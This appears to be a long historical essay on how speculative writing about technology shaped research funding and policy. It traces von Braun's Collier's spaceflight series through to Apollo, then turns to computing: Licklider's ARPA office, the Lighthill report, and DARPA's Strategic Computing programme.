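# How speculative writing about the future has steered technology research and policy

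## What futurist writing is and how its influence can be tested

Futurist writing is fiction or non-fiction that describes an unbuilt technology and its effects in enough detail for a reader to act on. It includes books about rockets, thinking machines and cities in orbit, as well as the essays and scenarios with predicted dates about artificial intelligence that have circulated since 2023. Engineers have sometimes acted on such writing when choosing careers, governments when opening programmes, and investors when founding companies. They nearly always had other reasons too, so the influence of the writing is hard to measure.

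A clause in American law shows why the influence of futurist writing is hard to trace. An act that became law in December 2003 organised federal research on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. It required officials to consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The phrase appears in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), in a list of activities that mostly concern grants, laboratories and training. The phrase is easy to find, but it is harder to establish where it came from and whether anyone acted differently because of it.

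### Forecast, scenario, advocacy, fiction

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, ideally with a date or a probability, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how events could unfold, written to help with planning, and its author may not think it the most likely course. Scenarios are a standard tool of professional foresight, which *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes as "the articulation of possible futures". Advocacy is meant to get readers to bring about a future or prevent it. Fiction makes no claim about what will happen, but it can reach people who would never read an engineering study. Audétat (2022) examined fiction's role in building shared pictures of the technological future.

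These labels describe how an author presents a piece of writing, but readers do not always take it that way. A minister can treat a scenario as a forecast. An advocate can put a plea in the form of a scenario and, when challenged, answer that it was never a prediction. A forecaster who warns of a disaster may frighten people into preventing it, which makes the forecast wrong but influential. Accuracy and influence therefore need to be judged separately. The sociologists Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as the difference between looking *into* the future and looking *at* it, which means studying how people use a picture of the future in the present to gather resources and coordinate their work.

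### How expectations act on research

Sociologists of expectations call such pictures "performative" because, as Nerlich (2017) explains, portraying a future in a certain way prompts actions, such as investment, that bring that future closer. Three accounts of how this happens are useful for the cases from spaceflight to AI.

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study technology and society, described the promise-requirement cycle. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, had already made its central claim, that people convert promises into requirements, and he followed the conversion at several levels, including the worldwide race for high-definition television. An invented case shows the steps. A physicist writes that a new kind of battery could let airliners fly without kerosene. The idea is vague, but it addresses a problem that politicians already worry about, and the physicist is well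 regarded, so a ministry lists electric flight among its priorities. An expert panel settles on a figure for the energy the battery must store per kilogram, and the figure becomes a requirement. The ministry sets aside a budget for work towards it, which gives researchers what Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, call a "protected space". Laboratories apply for the money and promise to get halfway in five years. Five years later evaluators check whether they did, and the laboratories return with a revised promise. By this second round, many people have obligations that did not exist when the physicist's article came out.

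Governments can bind themselves in the same way. Bareis and Katzenbach compared the AI policy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany and argued that these documents produce a "lock-in". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises this as a situation in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

The cycle can also stall. Borup and Konrad say that repeated rounds may narrow the gap between promise and activity, but not always. They also describe a related "hype-disappointment cycle", in which expectations grow, collapse and sometimes grow again in altered form. Vague promises are one cause of these problems. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* covers organic electronics and drug delivery, two fields that worked under the broad promise of nanotechnology. Open-ended promises were influential in policy discussions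 there, but companies hesitated to invest in concrete products because nobody had specified who would want them. Writing that influences policy may therefore fail to attract commercial investment.

The promise also changes with each turn of the cycle, so a battery promised for airliners may end up in lawnmowers. A gap between the original text and the funded work should therefore be expected even when the text had a great deal of influence, and the gap alone does not show that the text had no effect.

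Sociotechnical imaginaries are larger in scale and slower to change. Jasanoff defined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect to reach through science and technology. Jasanoff and Kim had introduced the concept earlier, in *Containing the Atom* (2009), to explain why the United States and South Korea treated nuclear technology so differently. In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology, and the guiding idea was containment. In South Korea, the guiding idea was "atoms for development". The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

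By this definition, a single author cannot have a sociotechnical imaginary. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, reserves the term for visions that other people have adopted and started working to make real. Companies and foundations can have imaginaries, as can nations. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles, found that the path from one person's vision to a shared imaginary is neither automatic nor linear. In one of its examples, from Sweden, technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the technologies failed to catch on more widely.

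The concept of imaginaries helps explain why a country was ready to listen to a particular book, but it is much less useful for linking a book to a decision. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society describes imaginaries as less explicit, less issue-specific and less goal-directed than policy agendas, which makes their influence on any one decision hard to observe. Most of the research also concerns recent events, whose outcomes cannot be known yet. Hendriks and colleagues counted fewer than ten historical studies among their 306.

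The historian Patrick McCray focuses on individuals. The policy blog Technology Liberation Front reports that he coined "visioneer" because he thought "futurist" too broad. A visioneer must have an ambitious vision of a future technology, do detailed scientific and engineering work towards it, and promote it to a wide public. McCray's archetype is Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed space colonies. His other main subject is O'Neill's former assistant Eric Drexler, who proposed building things with molecular machines. According to *A Future without Limits*, a review of McCray's book in Distillations, both men struggled to keep intellectual authority over the supporters they had attracted, and Drexler eventually lost control of his vision to chemists who preferred a more incremental programme. Detailed engineering work makes a visioneer more credible, but it also gives other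 people something specific to take over.

### From a text to a decision

None of these accounts says exactly how a given text gets to a given budget line or statute. There are five main routes.

Some readers choose a career because of a book about the future. They might read it at fifteen, train in the field it describes, and be working in it when funding arrives twenty years later. Letters and memoirs record such cases, but the book's influence is easy to overestimate, because someone who would have become an engineer anyway will still remember reading it.

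Other readers take a goal from the text, such as a machine to build, a number to reach, or a sequence of steps to follow. This is the most direct form of influence and the easiest to see, because the goal appears in programme documents, sometimes in the author's vocabulary.

An agency or laboratory that already wants money may also use a futurist vision to argue for it. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society notes that imagined futures help to justify new investment in science. In these cases the writing may affect the budget's size, timing or name without changing the applicants' plans. Redirection, where money won with the help of a vision goes to different work, is most likely in these cases because the applicants had that work in mind from the start.

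A text can also frighten people, and legislators may then write rules against the danger it describes, whether the author welcomes this or is appalled by it. Finally, the author or a wealthy reader may pay for the work directly. This removes the need to persuade a committee and makes the link between the text and the funding short enough to check.

On all five routes, it matters who is open to persuasion. Brown and Michael use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which the people most confident in a piece of knowledge are those who use it without producing it. Its producers know how uncertain it is, and outsiders committed to something else doubt it for their own reasons. Officials and investors are usually in the confident group. Scientists join them when raising money, and Brown and Michael see no necessary contradiction in a researcher who expresses doubts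 in the laboratory and makes promises in the boardroom. A book that doesn't impress specialists can therefore still persuade the people who control budgets.

### Four questions to ask of any case

*Is there a paper trail?* A paper trail means documents or testimony showing that a decision-maker read and used a particular piece of writing. A memo from the month of the decision is stronger evidence than an interview thirty years later, and testimony from someone with nothing to gain is stronger than the author's own. Close reading of the text cannot replace this evidence. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) analyses essays by the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. He acknowledges that his method shows how the essays construct authority but cannot establish whether they persuaded anyone. The same limit applies to Oldenburg and Papyshev, who analysed one manifesto-like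 text from each of three camps in the AI debate. They conclude that such narratives could enter policy-making and narrow its options, which is plausible, but their evidence comes only from the texts.

*What rival causes were at work?* A rival cause is another event or interest that could explain the same decision without the writing, such as a war, a foreign competitor or an agency defending its budget. If an agency asked for money before a book appeared, the book did not prompt the request, though it may still have helped the request succeed. Even when a rival cause is strong, the writing may have had some influence, because a crisis can lead a government to spend more while a book influences what it spends the money on. It is therefore more useful to ask which features of the decision the crisis does not explain.

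One test of a text's influence is whether the funded work matches what the text proposed. A match alone is weak evidence, since two groups working from the same physics may arrive at the same design without reading each other. It becomes strong evidence that the text supplied the goal if a paper trail also connects the text to the funding decision. A paper trail without a match suggests that the author persuaded the funders but the programme was redirected to other work. If there is neither a match nor a paper trail, there is little case for influence.

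One way to test the influence of futurist writing is to look at what happened in a comparable place or field without it. Jasanoff and Kim provide a model by comparing one technology in two countries where the public story about it differed. Hendriks and colleagues describe a similar study, in which Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff followed the innovation model of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to three countries. Britain turned it into a local cluster at Cambridge, Portugal into a nationwide network, and Singapore into part of a strategy of global alliances. A vision evidently does not determine how it is carried out. Comparing countries is difficult because people in the control country may have read the same books. A neighbouring field that never had a famous futurist is sometimes a better control than a neighbouring country.

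### Why remembered cases mislead

Suppose that 200 technologies each had a vivid book written about them, that another 200 had none, and that governments later funded ten from each group. The books made no difference, since five per cent of the technologies were funded either way. Yet a historian who starts from the ten funded technologies with famous books will find a visionary behind every one. This approach measures how often funded and remembered technologies had books. Testing the books' influence requires comparing how often technologies with and without books were funded, so the historian must also count the 190 books about technologies that governments did not fund, which hardly anyone reads now.

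Many failed forecasts have been forgotten. Brown (2003), writing about biotechnology in *Hope Against Hype*, says that early hopes are usually out of proportion to the results. Brown and Michael studied one such hope, the transplanting of animal organs into people. In the early 1990s a leading British company in the field predicted that clinical trials would take place in 1996. A decade later, many of the surgeons, researchers, regulators and others whom Brown and Michael interviewed looked back on those expectations as naive. The interviewees' explanations included commercial pressure and the influence of single-minded enthusiasts.

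People also misremember successes. Brown and Michael describe how people commonly redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened, and forget the chance organisational and material circumstances on which the outcome depended. A field that has won funding also has reason to claim a founder, as nanotechnologists did with a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. A founder makes a budget request look more respectable, and the founder's followers are unlikely to object. Documents from the time of a decision are therefore better evidence than anniversary speeches.

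Even people who have watched a promise fail draw different lessons from it. When Brown and Michael asked their interviewees about stem cells, then a new hope, a researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, known for its work on cloning, expected the field to meet the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon who had lived through the earlier disappointment did not expect obstacles on that scale because, he said, putting a pig's kidney into a human being went against basic biology and stem cells did not. Each was also helping or hindering stem cell research by saying so. People who cite past successes or failures in arguments about present funding usually have a stake in the outcome of the comparison.

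## Spaceflight writing and the American space programme, 1923–1969

In 1923 Hermann Oberth, a physicist from Romania's German-speaking minority, published *The Rocket into Planetary Space*, a short, equation-filled book. He argued that liquid-fuel rockets could leave the atmosphere, carry people and perhaps one day pay for themselves. Oberth later acknowledged how much Jules Verne's stories of travel to the Moon had influenced him, according to the American political scientist Howard McCurdy (1994), in *Space and the American Imagination*. Enthusiasts in Breslau founded a Society for Space Travel in 1927, and from 1930 its Berlin members test-fired small rockets on a disused army site. Spaceflight was a fad in Germany in those years, and its followers included a teenager named Wernher von Braun, who dreamed of leading an expedition to the Moon. Willy Ley, a science writer, introduced him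 to Oberth in 1930, according to Davey (2013), in *San Antonio & the Genesis of the Collier’s Series*.

The society had little money, but the German army had plenty and wanted a long-range weapon that the Treaty of Versailles did not forbid. Von Braun went to work for the army in 1932, and his team developed the V-2 missile, which concentration-camp prisoners assembled underground. The engineers went on planning space voyages in their spare time, and Davey writes that the Nazis arrested von Braun and held him for two weeks for diverting attention from weapons to space travel. The army gained a gifted recruit through spaceflight writing, but that writing had little to do with why it paid him.

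### From an unsold novel to *Collier's*

After the war the United States Army moved von Braun and about 120 German and Austrian colleagues to Fort Bliss in Texas, then cut its missile projects and left them with little work. Michael Neufeld, von Braun's biographer, writes in *NASA's First 50 Years* that von Braun decided in 1947 to win Americans over to spaceflight with a novel about Mars. He wrote it in 1948, and six former colleagues helped with a technical appendix. The story opens in 1980, after nuclear strikes from a space station have destroyed the Soviet Union. Ten ships then leave for Mars with seventy men. Getting the ships' parts and propellant into orbit takes 950 rocket launches in eight months, about four a day. The prose was wooden, and about eighteen publishers rejected the book. The novel was not published as von Braun wrote it until 2006.

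The appendix did better. *The Mars Project 1948 to 1956* (Jackson, 2022) traces it through a German monograph in 1952, an American edition called *The Mars Project* in 1953, and *Collier's*, a mass-market weekly. In November 1951 *Collier's* sent an editor, Cornelius Ryan, to a conference on the upper atmosphere in San Antonio, where he could not understand the equations on the blackboards. Von Braun, whose Nazi past still kept him from speaking at some events, started a conversation with him in the hotel bar. Over a long dinner, von Braun, the astronomer Fred Whipple and the physicist Joseph Kaplan won Ryan over to spaceflight. The first space issue came out on 22 March 1952, and seven more followed, the last in April 1954.

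The series presented the conquest of space as a sequence of four projects:

1. A three-stage rocket, fully reusable, with a winged top stage that would glide back to a runway. Von Braun could not make the economics work without reuse.
2. A rotating, wheel-shaped space station 1,075 miles up. It would circle the Earth every two hours in a near-polar orbit while the planet turned beneath it, and so pass over the whole surface in about a day. Its crew could watch the Soviet Union and, if ordered, attack it with nuclear missiles.
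3. An expedition to the Moon, with three ships and fifty men, which crews would spend six months assembling in the station's orbit.
4. The ten-ship expedition to Mars.

Little of this was new. Neufeld traces the idea of using the station as a weapon to Oberth, its wheel shape probably to a 1929 book by Hermann Noordung, and the winged spacecraft to the Austrians Max Valier and Eugen Sänger. The steps also depended on each other less than they appeared to. A fleet bound for Mars has to leave in the plane of the planets' orbits, but the station's orbit, chosen for spying and bombing, lay in a different plane, so in the novel the crews assemble the Mars ships elsewhere.

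*Collier's* added a mass readership, the realistic paintings of Chesley Bonestell, and confidence. Centauri Dreams' *Collier’s* (2012) reprints the opening editorial, which compared the plan favourably with the atomic bomb project, whose scientists had doubted that it would work. The editors wrote that the engineers needed only "time (about ten years), money and authority". Three books grew out of the articles, and in the last, *The Exploration of Mars* (1956), von Braun answered criticism that his plans were too big by cutting the fleet to two ships and twelve men. Walt Disney hired him and Ley to help make three television programmes, which reached millions of viewers between March 1955 and December 1957.

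### What the polls show

McCurdy argues that the space programme rose because science writers, engineers, industrialists and politicians worked together to create a popular culture of space exploration. He says older science fiction had inspired future rocket engineers, but most people did not think it described anything real. The writers and artists of the 1950s made space travel seem real, and so built political support for the plan that NASA, founded in 1958, later adopted.

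As his main evidence, he reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup they expected men in rockets to reach the Moon rose from 15 per cent in 1949 to 41 per cent in 1957. Three later summaries of the polling record add detail: Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* (2026), Huffington Post's *Polls of Future Past* (2015) and Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
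| 1949 | Will men in rockets reach the Moon within 50 years? | 15% yes |
| About 1955 | The same | 38% yes |
| 1957 | When will men reach the Moon? | About 40% within roughly 25 years; 14% "never, silly" |
| 1959 | Will there be a landing within 20 years? | More than half yes |
| December 1959 | Which country will get there first? | 44% Soviet Union, 35% United States |
| May 1961 | Should the country spend $40 billion to send people to the Moon? | 33% for, 58% against |

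The rise from 15 to 38 per cent is the best evidence for McCurdy's argument. Gallup asked about the same fifty-year horizon both times, and the whole *Collier's* series, but none of the Disney programmes, appeared between the two polls. The 1957 question was different, and Sputnik, the first satellite, went up in October of that year, so some of the later increase may be due to the satellite. Nobody can say how much of even the earlier rise was due to *Collier's*, because it had other possible causes. Bonestell and Ley published a best-selling book of space paintings in 1949, the film *Destination Moon* came out in 1950, and children's television had many programmes about space cadets.

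Public belief in a Moon landing also did not guarantee support for funding one. In *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions*, the historian Roger Launius shows that through the 1960s most Americans did not think the Apollo Moon programme was worth its cost. The one exception was a poll at the time of the landing in July 1969.

The evidence of influence on Congress is thinner. McCurdy cites a government memorandum of August 1958 about congressmen who complained that President Eisenhower's $343 million space programme lacked boldness and imagination, but Sputnik had been in the news for ten months by then. He accepts that promoters could not win approval for lunar and planetary exploration by appealing to the spirit of adventure until they tied it to the Cold War. He also observes that industrial and military leaders, not the *Collier's* group, rallied behind a strong programme after Sputnik.

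### Missiles, Sputnik and the choice of the Moon

Those leaders already had rockets. A columnist for SpaceDaily (2003) estimated that the American armed services spent about $220 billion on rocket technology between 1951 and 1963, against about $135 billion for Apollo, both in 2003 dollars. The estimate is rough, but military missile spending plainly paid for much of the groundwork for Apollo. The first American in space rode an Army Redstone missile. The Saturn rocket family began as a Defense Department project. *Aerospace Alphabet*, a chapter in a history of the Saturn, reports that the designers clustered eight engines of the type used in the Jupiter missile to save about $60 million and as much as two years.

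This inheritance worked against the first step of von Braun's plan because missiles fly only once. Rand Simberg argues in *Getting Over 'Apolloism'* (The New Atlantis, 2016) that the rush to put men in space on top of missiles, instead of waiting for space planes, locked the country into expensive single-use rockets.

Von Braun also departed from his own sequence. Within months of Sputnik he was proposing to launch a man in a simple capsule on a short flight atop a Redstone rocket. Hugh Dryden, director of NASA's predecessor agency, compared the idea to shooting a young lady from a circus gun. In 1958 and 1959 von Braun published a story in a Sunday newspaper supplement about two men who fly to the Moon without stopping at a space station.

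The months before Kennedy's decision are a better test of the writing's influence than the polls. The *Collier's* articles and the Disney programmes had been circulating for years, so their effect on officials should have changed little between 1960 and 1961, but the Soviet record in space did change. John Logsdon (1970) recounts in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* that NASA had settled on a lunar landing as its long-term goal in 1959, and in 1960 asked Eisenhower for permission to start building the Apollo spacecraft. His science advisers put the cost of a landing at $34 billion to $46 billion, and in December Eisenhower told the agency that he would approve no project aimed at one. In late March 1961 NASA took the request to President Kennedy, who put off his decision. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, and a week later Cuban forces crushed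 the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), dated 20 April, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, or whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, told Logsdon that Kennedy would have chosen a scientific spectacular on Earth if he had found one as convincing. Wiesner's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of space enthusiasm had won Kennedy over. In Logsdon's interviews, Kennedy's advisers talked about prestige, the Soviets and the reaction in Congress, and none of them mentioned a book or a magazine.

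Von Braun's answer to Kennedy's questions, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), shows why the station lost. He reasoned that the Soviets, who had a rocket that could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, could launch a small crewed laboratory that same year, while the Americans would have to wait until 1964 for the first Saturn. Landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet one, which neither side had. He therefore gave the United States "an excellent chance" of getting there first, in 1967 or 1968. The station was a poor choice for a race because it was the easier project. Von Braun's advice may not have been decisive, since Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), signed a day earlier, already named a lunar landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic contest the country could win.

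Gagarin's flight explains why Kennedy acted and why he was willing to spend so much, but not why a Moon landing was ready to be chosen. NASA's planners had picked it in mid-1959, and Logsdon stresses that they did so on technological grounds, as the logical successor to the one-man Mercury flights. The Army also had detailed lunar plans, including one by von Braun's team for a twelve-man outpost by the end of 1966. Spaceflight writing may have helped indirectly, by making a Moon landing seem a respectable thing for a government engineer to study.

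Apollo used almost none of the *Collier's* plan. Von Braun's centre at NASA had long favoured launching the lunar ship in pieces and joining them in Earth orbit, which would have kept some of the construction work he had described. On 7 June 1962 he dropped that approach and endorsed the method NASA used, in which a small lander separates from the main ship in orbit around the Moon and later rejoins it (Neufeld, 2007, *Von Braun and the Lunar-Orbit Rendezvous Decision*).

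### The sequence returns

After winning the race to the Moon, NASA returned to the old sequence of goals. Thomas Paine, who ran the agency in 1969, admired von Braun and fondly remembered the *Collier's* and Disney series, which is the closest this case comes to documentary evidence of their influence. When President Nixon's Space Task Group asked what should follow Apollo, George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, proposed a reusable shuttle, a station and continued exploration of the Moon. Paine had von Braun's centre add Mars. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2018) gives the timetable that NASA presented on 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first landing, under which astronauts would leave for Mars on 12 November 1981 and arrive on 9 August 1982.

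Von Braun presented the plan, but Neufeld believes von Braun doubted Paine's strategy. A year later he told Logsdon that he was "definitely not" the agency's "Mars or bust guy". Nixon's administration rejected the plan within six months, and in January 1972 Nixon approved only the shuttle.

The station had to wait until January 1984, when President Reagan gave NASA ten years to build one. In 1989 the first President Bush announced a return to the Moon and a journey to Mars, and NASA's planners proposed a shuttle, a station, a lunar base and then Mars, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars. That plan also collapsed. By then the magazine was no longer the only inspiration. Bush's speechwriter told McCurdy that he had been moved by the real space programme of the 1960s.

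The historian Dwayne Day named this sequence the "von Braun paradigm" in 1994. Neufeld agrees that it seems to have shaped NASA's planning from 1969 to 2004, though least at the end, but he offers a partial rival explanation. A probe found in 1962 that Venus was hot enough to melt lead, and hardly anyone took an interest in asteroids until the 1990s, so planners who wanted to send people beyond Earth orbit had only the Moon and Mars left. This explains the destinations but not the station. Uncrewed satellites had taken over the spying that von Braun wanted it for, Apollo had reached the Moon without it, and in 1969 NASA could not explain its purpose clearly to politicians. The agency still placed it ahead of the Moon and Mars, as *Collier's* had. The writing influenced what NASA thought it should build next more clearly than what presidents were willing to fund.

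## Computing: Licklider, the Fifth Generation and WarGames, 1960–1993

Von Braun spent two decades trying to persuade the people who controlled budgets, but J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who wrote about the future of computers, controlled a budget himself two years after his best-known essay came out. In the 1980s a book about a Japanese computer project and a Hollywood film about a teenage hacker also reached officials in Washington, but their writers had no say in how officials used them.

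### An essay whose author held the budget

In 1960, people who wanted a computer to solve a problem usually had to work it out beforehand, take it to a programmer and wait. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) asked readers to imagine directing a battle on that schedule. The commander formulates the problem today and sees a programmer tomorrow. Next week the computer spends five minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds on the calculation, then produces a sheet of paper twenty feet long. Licklider wanted people and computers to work on a problem together while it was still unfolding, and he hoped the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would help them find the right question as well as the answer.

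Some of the technology already existed. Licklider had taken part in an MIT study of air defence that led to SAGE, a network of computers that took in radar data and helped direct fighter aircraft. Its first computers went into service in 1958. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of a later American programme, credits SAGE with pioneering computer networks, computer graphics and time-sharing, in which one computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine.

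In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing research office and hired Licklider to run it. Roland and Shiman attribute the choice to his reputation, his experience with military projects and the agenda he already had. The essay had set out that agenda, but his record would have made him a strong candidate even without the essay.

Licklider spent heavily on time-sharing. His largest grant went to Project MAC at MIT, where he had taught. He helped a former colleague there, Robert Fano, develop the proposal, apparently reviewed it alone, and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. While at ARPA, he also gave early support to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who wanted computers to augment human intellect. Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse and on-screen editing in 1968. The terms of ARPA's grants were loose.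 Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Licklider left ARPA in 1964 and, after working at IBM, returned to MIT to direct Project MAC.

Licklider's successors shared his aims, partly because directors of the office usually chose their own replacements. Licklider recruited his own, Ivan Sutherland, who promoted computer graphics. Licklider also talked about an "intergalactic computer network" years before the office built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. ARPANET's first four nodes went live in 1969. Larry Roberts, who ran the project, expected researchers to use it to share distant computers, but e-mail made it popular.

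The military would probably have paid for some form of interactive computing anyway, because it needed machines that could keep up with events. Licklider gave the work a much wider purpose and gave universities the money to pursue it. Once he was signing the grants, his essay did not have to win over any official. This is therefore the clearest match between a text and a programme in computing, but it is weak evidence that the text persuaded anybody.

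### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid mechanics, for a report. Lighthill described the report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of attempts to join the two by building robots and general problem-solving programs. He argued that methods that worked on small puzzles failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew explosively.

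The Council published Lighthill's survey, with replies from Stuart Sutherland, Donald Michie and others, in a volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (1973). The American AI pioneer John McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors whose work he had consulted but cited no specific papers. The Council nevertheless cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities.

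The link between the text and the decision is direct, because the funder commissioned the text to help it decide. But American AI researchers also had a bad decade, for other reasons. In 1970 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without military relevance. It repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept its new habits. In 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. George Heilmeier, who took over the agency in 1975, required every project to have milestones and cut speech research sharply when it missed its targets. He said that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Licklider, who had returned in 1974 to run his old office, left after clashing with him. By fiscal year 1980 basic research had fallen from about 60 to 42 per cent of the office's budget.

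British AI research would therefore probably have lost some funding even without Lighthill's report, but the report may explain how deep the cuts went. Heilmeier moved American researchers towards applied work, but they still had a funder, whereas British researchers depended much more on the one council that had asked for the report.

### Japan's plan and an American book

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then ever denser chips. The fifth was to have something like human intelligence. The project's plan described a technology that did not exist, and other governments read it closely.

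In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck used Japan's plan to warn that America would be in deep trouble without a national effort of its own. They argued that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis, would dominate computing by the 1990s. Feigenbaum was a leader in the field, and the New York Review of Books pointed out that he had co-founded two companies selling AI software. Both companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won contracts under DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, the main American answer to Japan.

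The order of events shows how much of that programme the book could have caused.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Robert Kahn takes over DARPA's computing office on condition that its budget grows |
| October 1981 | MITI announces the Fifth Generation |
| September 1982 | Kahn proposes a six-year programme costing $648–730 million, with a peak of $225 million a year |
| April 1983 | Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, discusses a first-year request of $50 million with congressional staff |
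| May 1983 | Kahn's new draft puts the first phase at $689 million |
| October 1983 | The final plan costs about $600 million in its first phase, starting at $50 million and levelling out at $150 million a year |
| December 1983 | President Reagan signs the appropriation |

Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their book in 1983, after Kahn had written his first proposal. Kahn had wanted more money for computing since 1979. He thought the cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers short of money, and that chips, AI and computers with many parallel processors were all ready for rapid progress. The Japanese announcement gave him a further reason. In the 1982 proposal he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". The book did not increase the planned funding either, since by October 1983 the planned peak was lower than it had been a year before.

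The book could still have influenced Congress. Roland and Shiman trace much of the alarm in Congress to the book, and Feigenbaum testified to a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend substantially more than $50 million. In the remarks that Roland and Shiman quote, however, Battista did not mention the book. He talked about Japan's success with cars and microelectronics, which had already given Congress reason to worry.

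Cooper and Kahn were less worried. They visited Japan and came back convinced that it was far behind the United States and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and said he had gone to Japan to gather material for the argument. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, though it withdrew its funding before they finished. Cooper's testimony is still persuasive because it reflects badly on him. The drafts also support it, since in May 1983 Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main foreign rival while the programme he was proposing stayed much the same.

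Some of the alarm was sincere. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, took the Japanese plan seriously, and Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, began writing to the heads of computer companies as soon as he heard of it. But the people who wrote the budget used the race with Japan mainly to win support for a plan they already wanted. Washington heard a similar argument about AI from 2017 onwards, with China in Japan's place.

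European governments had also started planning before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out. A British committee under John Alvey reported in 1982, and in 1983 ministers approved the Alvey programme, with about £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government. Some of the money went to AI, a decade after the Lighthill report. The European Community's ESPRIT programme began its main phase in 1984 with about 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's unit of account, half of it from industry. Japan spent roughly 54 billion yen on the Fifth Generation. Tokyo's announcement is much more likely than the book to have been a common cause of these programmes, though European officials were already worried about American and Japanese computer firms when it came.

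### What Strategic Computing delivered

Kahn and Cooper agreed that DARPA should spend the money but not on what it should promise. Kahn wanted to build up the underlying technology and see what it made possible. Demanding exact results in advance, he liked to say, was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. Cooper thought that Congress would pay only for products with dates attached. While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer new to the agency, rewrite the proposal around three military applications:

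- a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army
- a "pilot's associate" to help Air Force pilots fly and fight
- a battle-management system for the Navy

The vehicle was to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its way by landmarks, avoid obstacles and report what it saw. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while ordinary computers ran 30 to 40 million. All of this had to fit in no more than 15 cubic feet. Kahn asked experts how far their fields could get in five or ten years, and their estimates became dates on a chart, which broadly fits the promise-requirement cycle.

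The Pentagon's Defense Science Board endorsed the programme in December 1984, but two of its panel members dissented on AI. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

He had a point. DARPA spent about $1 billion extra on computing between 1983 and 1993 and did not get machine intelligence. Expert systems worked when programmers built them for a single task, but the general-purpose versions in the plan did not materialise. Martin Marietta, the contractor for the driverless vehicle, had to stage public demonstrations before the new technology was ready. Its engineers feared an embarrassing failure and stayed with components they trusted, so the project held back some of the research it was meant to advance.

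Other parts did well. By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, though DARPA's researchers could not yet handle speech in noisy, stressful surroundings. In 1990 the Army used a program called DART to plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. The greatest success was in parallel computers. Thinking Machines and Intel, two of the companies DARPA supported, took turns breaking the world speed record in 1991.

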